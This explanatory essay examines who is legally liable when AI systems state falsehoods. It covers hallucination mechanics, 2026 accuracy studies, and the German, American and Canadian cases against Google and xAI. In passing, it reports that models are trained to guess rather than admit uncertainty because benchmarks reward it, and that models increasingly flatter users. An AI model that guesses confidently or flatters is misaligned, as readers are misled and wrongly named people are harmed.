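# False statements with no liar: who answers for what AI systems get wrong

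## How a false statement can come about with no one lying

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by calculating which words are likely to come next, based on patterns in an enormous body of existing writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and so do AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results. Most of what they produce is accurate, but some of it is false, and the false sentences tend to look just like the true ones. Researchers call a fluent statement by a language model a hallucination if it is false or has no source.

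A false statement can do as much damage as a lie even if no one lied. In July 2026, people who searched for a shop named Anna Mae's Bakery found an AI Overview that falsely stated it was closing on July 31. No one at Google had written that statement, but MediaPost's *Bakery Owner Panicked After AI Overview Hung A Closing Sign* (2026) describes how it alarmed the owner.

Lawyers, judges and philosophers disagree about who should answer for a falsehood like that. Some see the company as a publisher, responsible for whatever it puts before the public. Others see the falsehood as a defect in a product, or as careless advice. Still others think the reader should have checked, because the company had warned about mistakes. The disagreement is hard to settle because older rules about false statements mostly assume that a person made the statement, and base responsibility on what that person believed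 or should have found out.

### Lies, mistakes and carelessness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the traditional definition of lying as making a statement that one believes false to another person, with the intention that the other person believe it. The statement does not have to be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tries to mislead his guards by telling them that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, and the comrade happens to be there. The prisoner has still lied, because he believed his statement was false. Under the same definition, someone who repeats a false statement while believing it true has not lied.

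Several philosophers dispute the last part of the definition, holding that a person can lie without intending to deceive anyone. The philosophy article *Lying and Deception* discusses this dispute. It matters little here, because even without that part, the definition still requires a liar to believe the statement is false.

People can also say false things without lying. Suppose a man tells a driver that the bridge is open when it is shut. He may have read the official notice that morning, an hour before the authorities changed it, which would be an honest mistake. He may be relying on a memory from last month that he could easily have checked, which would be careless. Or he may neither know nor care whether the bridge is open and just want the driver to go away. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this kind of talk, made without concern for truth, bullshit.

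A hallucination does not fit any of these descriptions well. Even an honest mistake requires a speaker who believed something false. Whether a language model has beliefs is an open question, as is whether its output counts as an assertion. The people and companies who might have to pay for the damage usually had no belief about the sentence, because it did not exist until the program generated it for a reader.

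A person can still lie through a machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who enters false answers at a cash machine, which is only an intermediary between the liar and people at the bank. People can lie through AI systems in the same way, on a larger scale. According to the FBI, an Oregon man used AI Overviews "poisoned" with false information to convince women that he was a professional American football player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of victims, as reported by Dupré (2026) in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*. If the allegation is right, that case began with an ordinary liar, unlike the harder cases, in which no one lies.

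### How a language model produces a false sentence

A model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step the program computes a probability for every token that could come next, selects one, adds it to the text and starts again. Nothing in this loop checks whether the finished sentence is true. The selection usually involves some chance, which is one reason the same question can get a right answer today and a wrong one tomorrow. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes ten weeks of putting the same questions to leading chatbots every day. Many answers were reliable, but others presented old rules as current, and in a handful of cases a chatbot's answers were clearly inconsistent.

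In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining, the stage in which developers fit a model to a huge collection of text, would lead to errors even if the text contained none. They don't blame the method of producing one word at a time, since human speakers do the same.

Their argument compares two tasks: writing a valid sentence, and judging whether a given sentence is valid. Any model that can write can also serve as a judge. One simply counts a sentence as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. So if the model does badly as a judge, it must also do badly as a writer, and the relation between the two error rates is

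err ≥ 2 · err_judge − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_judge is how often it misjudges sentences drawn from an even mix of valid and false ones. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false sentences it could produce. The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text. For a question about someone's birthday, the middle term is tiny because there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, and ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero. So, as a rule of thumb, a model's error rate when generating sentences is at least about twice its error rate when judging them.

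The rule matters most for facts that follow no pattern. Spelling has regularities that a model can learn, but birthdays do not, so a model can learn a date only if it appears in the training text. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in that text, a freshly pretrained model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. Kalai asked DeepSeek-V3 for his own birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and three attempts produced three different wrong dates. Einstein's birthday does not cause this problem because it appears so often. Private individuals and small firms are much more like Kalai than Einstein in this respect, which is a concern for their reputations.

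Developers then refine the pretrained model, partly to make it more truthful, but the usual way of scoring models rewards guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine were marked this way. They propose telling the model to answer only when its confidence exceeds some level t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. At t = 0.9, an error loses nine points, so guessing raises the average score only when the answer is more than 90% likely to be right.

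Most of the paper's authors work at OpenAI, and they blame the habits of the whole field. That seems fair but incomplete, because a developer also chooses what to train its own model for. Human raters contribute too. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews evidence that they prefer answers that agree with them, and developers train models on such preferences.

The same review cites a proof by Xu and others that no language model can be free of hallucinations across all possible inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program could avoid them by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and responding "I don't know" to everything else. Both points can be true. A system that abstains enough will rarely state a falsehood, but it will also be much less useful. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* also points to research showing that models have internal signals of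 their own uncertainty that developers could use.

Search summaries can go wrong in another way. The system retrieves web pages, and the model writes an answer from them. This helps with obscure facts, but a page may be wrong, and the model may then repeat the error. It may also combine accurate pages into a false answer. On September 24, 2026, the Regional Court of Aachen, in Germany, ruled in the case of a doctor who had recently left a post as chief physician. When people asked Google's AI Mode, a conversational form of search, why he had left, it answered with a serious criminal allegation against him. According to *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce a False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026), the underlying facts were accurate but concerned a different man. The court ordered Google to stop spreading three versions of the answer.

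### How often it happens

Published error rates for AI systems in 2026 range from a few per cent to more than 80%, and much of the variation comes from what the testers asked and what they counted.

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and business, gives Google's Gemini 4 Argon a hallucination rate of 4%, the lowest of any model as of autumn 2026. The next two models scored 11% and 14%. The 4% figure needs careful reading because the rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including refusals and partial answers. If a model gets 60 questions in 100 right and 4% of its other 40 responses are false, it has made fewer than two false statements. The rate measures how well a model avoids answering when it lacks the answer. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, on a question set from which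 the testers had removed items that had become too easy.

Questions with a false premise produce the worst results. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked 21 models about terms and entities that do not exist, drawn from a set of more than 60,000. Average hallucination rates reached 86.7% in some cases, and even leading models often failed to abstain, especially when the question assumed that the thing existed. Few people deliberately ask about things that do not exist, but many ask why a doctor lost a job without knowing whether there was anything discreditable about it.

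Google DeepMind has a test of how often models get simple questions right every time. Rojas (2026) reported in December, in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, that the top score was 92.4%.

The best available figures on the accuracy of AI Overviews come from the start-up Oumi, which checked 4,326 Google searches for the New York Times using a standard set of factual questions. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the summaries were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google moved to a newer model. Google said the study had "serious holes", but an error rate of 9% would mean millions of wrong answers an hour at Google's scale. The answers also became harder to check, because the linked sources failed to support 56% of the correct ones, up from 37%, according to The Decoder.

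Because of the American midterm elections, testers examined voting more closely than most subjects. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports a June test in which six models with web search switched on answered questions about voting in ten states. Of the English answers, 6% were inaccurate, 6% were outdated and 16% left out something a voter might need. Two answers gave the wrong date for Election Day. The researchers asked each question once and chose states partly because their rules had recently changed, so their rates probably overstate the national picture. An October study of seven chatbots found that 13.9% of answers were wrong or outdated and 5.9% could mislead a voter. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises that study, which McQue (2026) reported for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming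 political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a higher figure from the firm Forum AI, which found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of election answers, though a long answer has many chances to contain one.

Some kinds of error are becoming rarer. Губайловский's Russian-language report *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* says Stanford researchers found that the newest models almost never cite works that don't exist. However, none of these figures measures how often models falsely accuse real people or firms, which is the rate a court hearing a reputation case would most want.

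### Degrees of fault

The law usually makes people pay for harm they cause only if they were at fault, meaning that they had a certain state of mind or didn't take enough care. It recognises several degrees of fault, and the sale of a car with bad brakes can illustrate all of them.

- Intent: the seller knows that the brakes are failing and tells the buyer they are sound.
- Recklessness: the seller strongly suspects that the brakes are failing, decides not to look, and tells the buyer they are sound.
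- Negligence: the seller honestly believes the brakes are sound, but a reasonable seller would have tested them.
- Strict liability: the manufacturer took every reasonable care, one car left the factory with bad brakes anyway, and the manufacturer still pays for the injuries.

A claim is easier to prove when the law requires a lower degree of fault. Lying is the highest degree. In the United States, public figures who sue for defamation must prove "actual malice", which despite its name covers the two highest degrees: the defendant knew that the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Hallucinations are hard to classify this way because a company may know that its system produces some false sentences without knowing about the one that did the harm.

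### The subject and the reader

A false statement can hurt its subject, meaning the person or firm it is about. It can also hurt its reader, who may act on it.

Sentence A is "Firm X settled a fraud case with the state". Suppose Firm X has never faced such a case, but a company with a similar name has. Firm X loses customers because of the sentence, whether or not it sees it. The firm's natural recourse is defamation law, which protects reputation and requires publication, meaning that the statement reached someone other than its subject.

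Sentence B is "This mushroom is safe to eat". Suppose a chatbot says this about a poisonous species, and the person who asked eats the mushroom and falls ill. Defamation law wouldn't help, because nobody's reputation has suffered. The injured reader would instead sue for negligence or under product liability, the law on harm from defective goods. A reader who loses only money would more likely claim negligent misrepresentation, which covers carelessly given information that someone justifiably relies on.

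Real cases do not always fit these headings. Sentence A can also hurt a reader, such as a buyer who drops Firm X and pays more elsewhere. The bakery lost no honour when an AI Overview said it had closed, so a subject can face real losses without an obvious defamation claim. A voter who misses a deadline because of a chatbot loses neither money nor health, and fits none of the headings well. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* quotes the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which found that people follow incorrect advice from automated systems because they miss the signs of error or think the system's judgement is better than their own.

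A chain of parties connects the first fact to the final harm. For Sentence A, it might begin with a source website, a local newspaper that correctly reported the other company's settlement. A developer built the model, and a deployer, say a business-information service, offered it to its own customers. A user at one of those customers asked about Firm X and forwarded the answer to a reader, the purchasing manager who cancelled the order. The chain is often shorter. Google both develops and deploys AI Overviews, and the person who asks about a mushroom is usually the one who eats it. When the developer and the deployer are separate companies, each has some reason to blame the other, because the deployer did not build the model and the developer may never have heard of the service that used it.

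## The view that the company publishes what its system writes

A newspaper is responsible for what it prints, even if the reporter made an honest mistake. On the publisher view, a company is responsible in the same way for the sentences its AI system shows to people. The company chose the system, offered it to the public and displayed its output prominently, so the words count as the company's own. The lack of a human author doesn't prevent liability, because defamation law has held publishers liable for unintended falsehoods for more than a century.

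### Liability without intent

The House of Lords settled the point for English law in E. Hulton and Co v Jones (1910). A Sunday newspaper had printed a comic sketch of English visitors at a motor festival in Dieppe, including Artemus Jones, a churchwarden from Peckham who was there with a woman who was not his wife. The newspaper maintained that the character was fictional, but a real Artemus Jones, a barrister, sued, and his friends testified that they had thought the sketch was about him. A jury awarded him £1,750 and the Lords upheld the award. Lord Loreburn said that a defendant could not escape liability by proving what he had intended "in his own breast". The test was how reasonable readers who knew the circumstances would understand the words.

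Newstead v London Express (1940) went further, because the report was true. The Daily Express had reported the bigamy conviction of Harold Newstead, a thirty-year-old Camberwell man. It meant a barman, but a hairdresser of the same name and about the same age also lived in Camberwell, and he sued. The Court of Appeal held that the newspaper could be liable to the hairdresser even though every word was true of the barman. Sir Wilfrid Greene, one of the judges, reasoned that the party who puts words into circulation should bear the risk of coincidence, rather than the innocent person readers take them to describe. That reasoning applies beyond newspapers. The jury thought the harm was slight and awarded a farthing, the smallest coin in use.

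Many hallucinations about people are mix-ups of this sort, like the Aachen doctor whose name Google's AI Mode attached to another man's record. If anything, the doctor's position is stronger than the hairdresser's, because AI Mode made the false connection itself, while the Express printed nothing false about anyone and its readers made the connection themselves. The system's lack of any intention doesn't help the company either, since the Lords held in Hulton that the newspaper writer's intentions were irrelevant.

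Lawmakers and courts have since softened the rule. In England an innocent publisher can now offer a correction, an apology and compensation, and since 2013 claimants have had to show serious harm to their reputation. Canada has kept strict liability but allows a defence for publishers who responsibly report matters of public interest. The United States has departed furthest from the rule. In Gertz v. Robert Welch (1974), the Supreme Court ruled that states could not impose defamation liability on the media without fault. An American plaintiff must therefore show that the company was at fault, as well as that it published the hallucination.

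### Passing on other people's words

Defamation law does not treat everyone who handles a libel as its publisher. In Emmens v Pottle (1885), the Court of Appeal excused newspaper sellers who neither knew nor should have known that a paper they sold contained a libel. But Mudie's, a large circulating library, lost a case in 1900 because it kept lending a book after the publisher had advertised for copies to be returned. Nobody at Mudie's had the job of watching for such notices. American law draws a similar line between publishers and distributors. In Crookes v Newton (2011), the Supreme Court of Canada held that merely linking to a defamatory page does not publish what is on it.

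These allowances make sense for distributors because someone else wrote the words, a bookseller cannot sensibly read every book in the shop, and the injured person can sue the author. Google has asked for the same treatment for its AI search features, arguing that they only gather and display what is already on the web. The best argument for the publisher view is that the reasons for leniency no longer apply once a system composes a new sentence. No outsider wrote it, the company has the sources and can compare them with the result, and the injured person has no other author to sue.

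### The Munich judgment

A German court accepted almost all of that argument in 2026. On 28 May, in case 26 O 869/26, Munich Regional Court I (2026) ruled that Google was directly responsible for AI Overviews about two related publishing companies. One runs an online shop called Verlagshaus24, and its subsidiary publishes books and magazines on technology and history under the name GeraMond.

On 20 January 2026, a search for the shop's name and the German word for "scam" produced an overview that began by answering yes, the business was known for dubious practices. A search on 26 January produced a similar overview. The accusations across the two overviews were that the companies lured customers into subscription traps, changed names to avoid identification and sent bills based on phone calls that never took place. Google's autocomplete function suggested "scam" after the shop's name, so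 searchers did not have to think of the word themselves.

None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the disreputable companies named in the overviews, or said that they kept changing their names. The first source cited was a law firm's warning about a different business and did not mention the publishers. Google's system had apparently combined material about separate companies into one account.

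The publishers' lawyers complained by email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form, which they then used. A search on 10 February still brought up a text with similar main points. On 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews told readers not to confuse the shop with the dubious business.

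German law lets people demand an end to an infringement of their rights without proving fault, as the court expressly states in the German text of its judgment, LG München I (2026). The dispute was therefore about whether Google was a direct or an indirect infringer. A direct infringer causes the harm by its own conduct, while an indirect infringer contributes to harm done by others and has lighter duties. A search engine that merely makes pages findable is an indirect infringer, but it becomes a direct one if it adopts the content as its own. Courts judge this with some caution, from the viewpoint of a reasonable average user.

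The judges found that the overviews were Google's own content. They noted that the text answered the question in its own words and under its own headings, with a list of the supposed scam's features and advice on what to do. Google had also introduced the system and offered it to users, and only Google could influence the algorithms. But the judges gave most weight to the accusations that appeared in none of the linked pages. No one else had made these accusations, so it is hard to say that Google was passing them on.

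Google relied on two earlier rulings by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. In 2018 that court held that a search engine has to act only after it receives specific notice of an obvious infringement. It reasoned that a search engine has no contact with the people who write the pages it lists and cannot investigate them, and that people could not use the internet without search engines. The Munich judges thought neither reason applied to overviews, because Google could check an overview against the pages it drew on, and people can find their way around the web with ordinary links.

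The other ruling, from 2013, concerned Google's autocomplete, which had suggested "Scientology" and "fraud" to people typing a businessman's name. The Federal Court of Justice held Google responsible in principle for suggestions that its own program produced, but required it to act only once it knew of the infringement. The Munich judges said an overview was different because it gives the user an answer, whereas autocomplete only proposes a question.

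The judges also reasoned that Google's argument would leave people like the publishers with no one to sue over some falsehoods. The publishers could not sue the websites, since the websites had not made the accusations. If Google had to act only on obvious infringements, it could ignore any falsehood that took some investigation to expose. Partly for this reason, the judges refused to extend the search-engine privilege to AI Overviews. They also rejected the exemption in the EU's Digital Services Act for hosts, services that store material supplied by their users, because Google had done more than store material.

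The ruling does not clearly establish that Google is in the wrong the moment a false overview appears. The judges said that one might consider requiring a company to check a statement only after someone has complained about it. They did not have to decide this, because the publishers had complained and Google had still not compared the overview with its sources.

The judges' treatment of free speech is more open to objection. They classed the remark about dubious practices as an opinion, which German law protects more strongly than a statement of fact. But they gave this opinion less weight than usual because an algorithm produced it and it did not express any person's conviction. Google had to answer for the words as its own, yet could not claim the full protection that a speaker's own opinions receive. The two positions are compatible if responsibility comes from offering and controlling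 the system while free speech mainly protects what people think. Still, a company that loses on both counts has some reason to complain. The lower weight may not have changed the result, since the opinion also rested on a false connection with other firms.

Google also had to prove that the damaging factual claims were true, and complaints by unknown customers on review sites were not enough. But the judges refused to prohibit a claim that the publishers worked with a certain debt collection agency, because it was not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google and the publishers had not shown it to be false. They also refused to prohibit a general accusation that the publishers sold subscriptions unethically, which appeared in neither overview. At most, readers might have inferred it.

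The Munich court issued an interim injunction, backed by fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. It made no final finding of liability and awarded no damages. Jacqueline So reported in June that Google disagreed with the ruling, described the errors as "specific and narrow" and planned to appeal (*Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, 2026). By early December 2026 there was no public report of a decision on an appeal.

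### Other German rulings

Other German courts had already been moving in the same direction. In 2024 the Regional Court of Kiel ruled on a company-information website whose software read official register notices and wrongly reported that a firm faced deletion from the register for lack of assets. The operator blamed the automated process, but the court held the operator directly responsible because it had chosen to use the software to publish such information. The case is more useful in one way because it involved no language model, so the court reached its result without deciding anything about how such models work.

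In September 2025 the Regional Court of Hamburg issued an interim injunction against xAI after its chatbot Grok posted on the social network X that Campact, a German campaigning organisation, received public money. The court held that xAI had adopted the statement as its own because it appeared on Grok's account. The same month, the Regional Court of Frankfurt considered a competition law case in which an association of doctors objected to a Google AI Overview about a cosmetic operation. The court rejected the application because the text as a whole was not false, but accepted that a false overview could in principle be an abuse of Google's dominant position.

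The strongest judicial disagreement with the Munich ruling came four days later. On 1 June 2026 LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court in Berlin, dismissed an application by a perfume company in case 52 O 62/26 eV. People who asked Google for "fragrance twins" of well-known perfumes had received AI-written lists of cheaper imitations, and the company said this infringed its trade marks. Under EU law, Google would have infringed the marks only if it had used them in its own commercial communication and had some control over that use.

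The Berlin judges thought that a reasonably attentive user recognises the AI text as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to create content of its own, even without express references to the sources. They also found that Google had no determining influence on what the text said, which depended on information that others had published.

The facts and the law explain part of the difference. Other websites had compared the perfumes, while no website had made the overview's accusations against the Munich publishers. Trade mark liability also depends on whether users would associate the perfumes with Google's business, which is a different question from who made a statement. And the perfume company had expressly declined to argue that Google failed to act after learning of an infringement.

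But the two courts do disagree about how much control Google has, and Munich's view seems more convincing. The Berlin judges themselves describe the system as following instructions for summarising the pages it retrieves. Google's training and instructions therefore help shape the text, even if Google does not choose the individual words. The Berlin reasoning is stronger when a summary faithfully restates what others have written than when it adds something.

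The Aachen doctor's case belongs on the Munich side. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that a colleague alerted the doctor to the false answer on 28 August 2026. He wrote to Google that day, and Google said it would take no action. A lawyer's warning letter on 15 September did not help either, and further searches produced similar texts. The court then issued an interim injunction, holding Google responsible for the infringement.

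The law firm SKW Schwarz concludes from two of the German decisions, including the Munich one, that once people understand an AI answer as the provider's own statement, the provider can make little or no use of the privileges that protect search engines and hosts. German law seems to be heading that way, but most of these rulings come from regional courts in interim proceedings, and the Federal Court of Justice may rule differently.

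### Section 230 in the United States

American law poses an obstacle to this view that was absent from the German cases. In 1995 a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a user's post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Congress feared that such rulings would discourage moderation and responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information provided by "another information content provider". Under Zeran v. America Online (1997), a federal appeals court decision, this protection continues even after someone tells the service that a post is false, so a company covered by Section 230 is much safer from liability than Mudie's library was.

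Whether the section covers an AI system's answers depends largely on the word "another". The statute defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. If a developer is even partly responsible for creating what its model writes, the information does not come only from someone else, and the section does not protect the developer. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested this during the Supreme Court's hearing in Gonzalez v. Google in 2023, though the court did not decide the point. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have also said that it does not protect generative AI. Their view does not bind courts, which apply the words that Congress passed.

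A respectable argument against this view starts with search engines, which have long selected and rearranged other people's text with protection from the courts. Colin O'Kroley sued Google because a search result placed his name immediately after words about indecency with a child. The words came from a separate case in the same legal publication, and the shortened extract ran the two together. A federal appeals court ruled for Google in 2016, holding that Section 230 covered this sort of automated editing. A defender of AI Overviews can argue that they do the same thing but produce more grammatical text.

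Courts often decide such disputes by asking whether the service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful, a test that a federal appeals court developed in a 2008 case about the housing website Roommates.com. The test separates two kinds of AI error fairly well. If a website falsely says that a man has a conviction and an overview repeats the claim, the unlawful part came from the website, and Google has a plausible case for protection. If the overview takes one man's conviction from an accurate page and attributes it to another man, the system supplied the harmful part. O'Kroley's case is hard to classify this way because Google's extract created the unfortunate juxtaposition but did not assert that he had committed the offence, as the overview in the second example would.

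Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley took a similar approach in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023). They argue that AI output should not be categorically immune, and that whether it is immune will often depend on how the system works. A system that extracts passages from existing documents looks more like a search engine than one that composes new sentences does. This distinction gives companies a reason to quote their sources rather than paraphrase them. Quoting might improve accuracy, though a system could still quote a page about the wrong person.

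Appeals courts have recently disagreed about whether Section 230 protects recommendation algorithms. In Anderson v. TikTok (2024), one court held that it did not protect TikTok's recommendations because they were the company's own expression. In M.P. v. Meta (2025), another held that it did protect Facebook's ranking of posts. Both cases involved material that people had written or filmed. The TikTok ruling supports the view that a company publishes what its system writes, because if selecting a video counts as the company's own speech, composing a sentence presumably does too. The Meta ruling weakens that view less than it may seem to, because ranking posts does not change their content.

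Some defendants have not used Section 230 as a defense. OpenAI won Walters v. OpenAI in a Georgia court in 2025 without relying on it. The reasons may be tactical, since a company that presents its chatbot as a capable writer may not want to tell a judge that other people wrote the chatbot's output.

### MacIsaac v. Google

Canada looked like a promising place to test the publisher view, because its defamation law is close to the old English rule and has no general equivalent of Section 230. In December 2025 the Cape Breton fiddler Ashley MacIsaac learned that an AI Overview described him as a sex offender when the Sipekne'katik First Nation, north of Halifax, confronted him with the text and cancelled a concert. The First Nation later apologised publicly.

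MacIsaac sued Google in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice in February 2026, seeking $1.5 million. According to the Canadian Press report carried by CKOM, the statement of claim alleged that the overview falsely described him as convicted of sexual assault, internet luring involving a child and assault causing bodily harm, and as listed on the national sex offender registry. MacIsaac had said earlier that the material came from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name.

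The plaintiff mainly accused Google of publishing a defamatory statement. According to the Irish Examiner's *Canadian fiddler sues Google*, the plaintiff also sought to hold Google liable for "foreseeable republication", the harm done as others passed the statement on. The plaintiff further alleged that the overview had a defective design, and that Google knew or should have known the overview could return false information.

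To justify punitive damages, MacIsaac's lawyers compared the overview with a human spokesperson. They argued that a company would face a large award if a spokesperson made these accusations on its behalf, and that it should not owe less because it used software it had created and controlled. The comparison treats the overview as a proxy assertion, one that Google made through another's words. Fairness clearly supports the comparison, since otherwise a company could reduce its liability by replacing its spokespeople with software. The comparison is weaker as a case for punitive damages, because courts usually award them for especially bad conduct, and a spokesperson who invents a criminal record has behaved much worse than a company whose software confused two men. MacIsaac also sought punitive damages on the ground that Google had responded with indifference and never apologised or fully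 retracted the statement. Google had said in December that its summaries change frequently and that it uses such mistakes to improve the system.

No court decided any of this. MacIsaac's side ended the case by filing a notice of discontinuance on 29 July 2026, according to *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (Ridder, 2026). The notice gave no reasons, and neither MacIsaac nor Google answered Ridder's questions. CBC's *Musician Ashley MacIsaac ends lawsuit over Google AI summary* (2026) reported only that he had ended the suit with a notice filed in July. The discontinuance could reflect a settlement, the cost of litigation or something else, so we can't infer from it whether the claim was sound.

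### Can a company review billions of answers?

The main objection to the publisher view is practical. A newspaper editor can read every story before it is printed, but no staff could read all the answers that an AI system generates on demand for each user. Critics say that a law treating the company as the author of every answer would punish it for failing to do something impossible. The company might then withdraw a service that is right most of the time.

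Part of the reply is that strict liability has never depended on a failure to check. The Express could hardly have looked up every Harold Newstead in Camberwell before reporting a trial, but Greene reasoned that someone had to bear the risk and the newspaper had created it. A company that generates billions of answers creates more of that risk than any newspaper did, and earns more from doing so. It would be strange to excuse the company because it makes too many statements to read.

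A company can prevent errors without reading each answer. The Munich judges suggested automatic controls that compare an overview with its sources. A developer could require stronger evidence before its system links a named person to a crime, or have the system decline to answer when two people share a name. Google told the Munich court that liability would make AI in search impossible, but offered no evidence.

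Automatic checking, however, can also block true statements. In Oumi's February test of AI Overviews, a filter that blocked every answer not supported by its linked sources would have removed more than half of the correct answers. Google could improve its links, but a company that fears lawsuits may still prefer to say nothing about anyone's criminal record, including those of people the public has good reason to know about. People with something to hide could also exploit the rule by objecting to true statements, especially in Germany, where the company may have to prove that a damaging claim is true.

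A rule that takes effect only after notice would ease these worries, and it would still have applied to Google in Munich and Aachen. But a complaint could not have prevented the damage to MacIsaac, who lost his concert before he knew the overview existed. The system also writes a new text for each search, so removing one answer may not remove the falsehood. The Munich judges granted the injunction even though the original overviews had already stopped appearing, because Google had given no binding undertaking and the algorithms might produce the claims again. To be of much use, notice would have to oblige the company to suppress the false claim however it is worded.

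The objection is therefore fairly strong against making a company pay damages for every false answer from the moment it appears. It is much weaker against ordering the company to stop once the subject has explained the mistake, because the company then has to examine only one claim rather than read billions of answers.

### What the view means for the firm and the mushroom eater

The publisher view suits Sentence A, "Firm X settled a fraud case with the state". The business-information service published the sentence by showing it to its customer, much as the Kiel website published the false notice about a firm's deletion. Firm X would not have to prove that anyone at the service believed or intended anything. The local newspaper that started the chain reported the story correctly, so it is not responsible for the error. In England, Firm X would have to show serious financial loss, and the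 cancelled order would help show it. In the United States, it would have to deal with Section 230 and prove fault.

It is less clear whether the developer is responsible under this view. The Munich judges relied on Google both offering the overviews and controlling the algorithms, but here two companies share those roles. The deployer looks more like the publisher, since it chose to show the answers to its customers. In an American court, though, the deployer could argue that the sentence came from "another information content provider", namely the developer. If that argument succeeded, Firm X would have to sue the developer instead. Firm X could also sue the user who forwarded the answer, since repeating a defamatory statement counts as publishing it. However, the law often protects people who pass on information in good faith to someone with a proper interest in it.

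Publication also requires an audience. If the only person who saw the answer was an employee of Firm X checking what chatbots said about the firm, the firm would have little to sue over. This requirement can make cases hard to prove, because each user may get a different text and perhaps nobody else keeps a copy.

The view also does not help everyone who is the subject of a false statement. In the 1890s a Welsh newspaper wrongly reported that an engineering firm had gone out of business. People read more or less the same thing about Anna Mae's Bakery in an AI Overview. In Ratcliffe v Evans (1892), the Court of Appeal allowed the engineering firm to recover for lost trade, but treated its claim as malicious falsehood rather than libel. Malicious falsehood requires malice, which is very hard to find when no one has lied.

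The view offers almost no help with Sentence B, "This mushroom is safe to eat". Even if the words were the company's own, the person in hospital would have no defamation claim. They would have to show that the company owed its readers a duty, such as a manufacturer's duty not to sell a dangerous product or an adviser's duty to take care.

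## The view that the system is a defective product

Product liability concerns the product that caused an injury. If a toaster catches fire, the owner has to show that something was wrong with the toaster, and it does not matter what anyone at the factory knew or intended. On the product view, the law should treat an AI system the same way when it tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is safe.

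American courts developed the rule for people who could not prove carelessness. In Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co. (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand, and she could not say what the bottler had done wrong. The Supreme Court of California let her win by inferring negligence from the accident. Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but thought the company should pay even if it had been careful. He reasoned that a manufacturer can anticipate hazards that the public cannot, and that it can insure against injuries and spread the cost among its customers. The same court adopted his approach in 1963, and most other states followed.

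Traynor's reasoning fits hallucinations well. Nobody at the company knew of the false sentence before the system produced it, but the company knows a great deal about the system. Before release, it can ask the model the same question ten thousand times and count the wrong answers, which no newspaper can do with a reporter. It also decides how to train the model, which affects how often the model guesses.

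The objection that nobody can review billions of answers is also weaker against the product view than against the publisher view. A car maker crash-tests only a few of its cars, and the legal question is whether the design was good enough.

But a product can injure someone without being defective, as any kitchen knife can. The injured person still has to prove a defect, and American law recognises three kinds.

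### Kinds of defect

A product has a manufacturing defect when it differs from its maker's design, as when one car leaves the factory with bad brakes. The AI equivalent might be a server running a damaged copy of a model. An ordinary hallucination is not a manufacturing defect, because it comes from the same model everyone else uses, working as built.

A claimant could argue that each answer is a separate unit and that a false one has a manufacturing defect. This would help the claimant greatly, since a maker's care is no defence to a manufacturing defect. But the argument seems a stretch, because customers get access to a system, and each answer is a use of that system, much as a journey is a use of a car.

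A product can also be defective because it does not warn users of a risk they would not otherwise know about. Chatbots usually carry a notice that they can make mistakes, so a claimant would have to show that the notice was too vague or too easy to miss, and that a better one would have changed what happened.

That leaves design defects, which every unit has because the maker planned the product badly. Most of the argument about AI systems concerns these defects, and courts use two main tests to identify them.

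Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. The test works well for exploding bottles but is harder to apply to chatbots, because most people know that chatbots make mistakes but few expect a confident, detailed and false answer about whether a mushroom is poisonous. Another problem is that people expect less of chatbots as they hear more about hallucinations, so an unreliable product could pass the test because its unreliability is well known.

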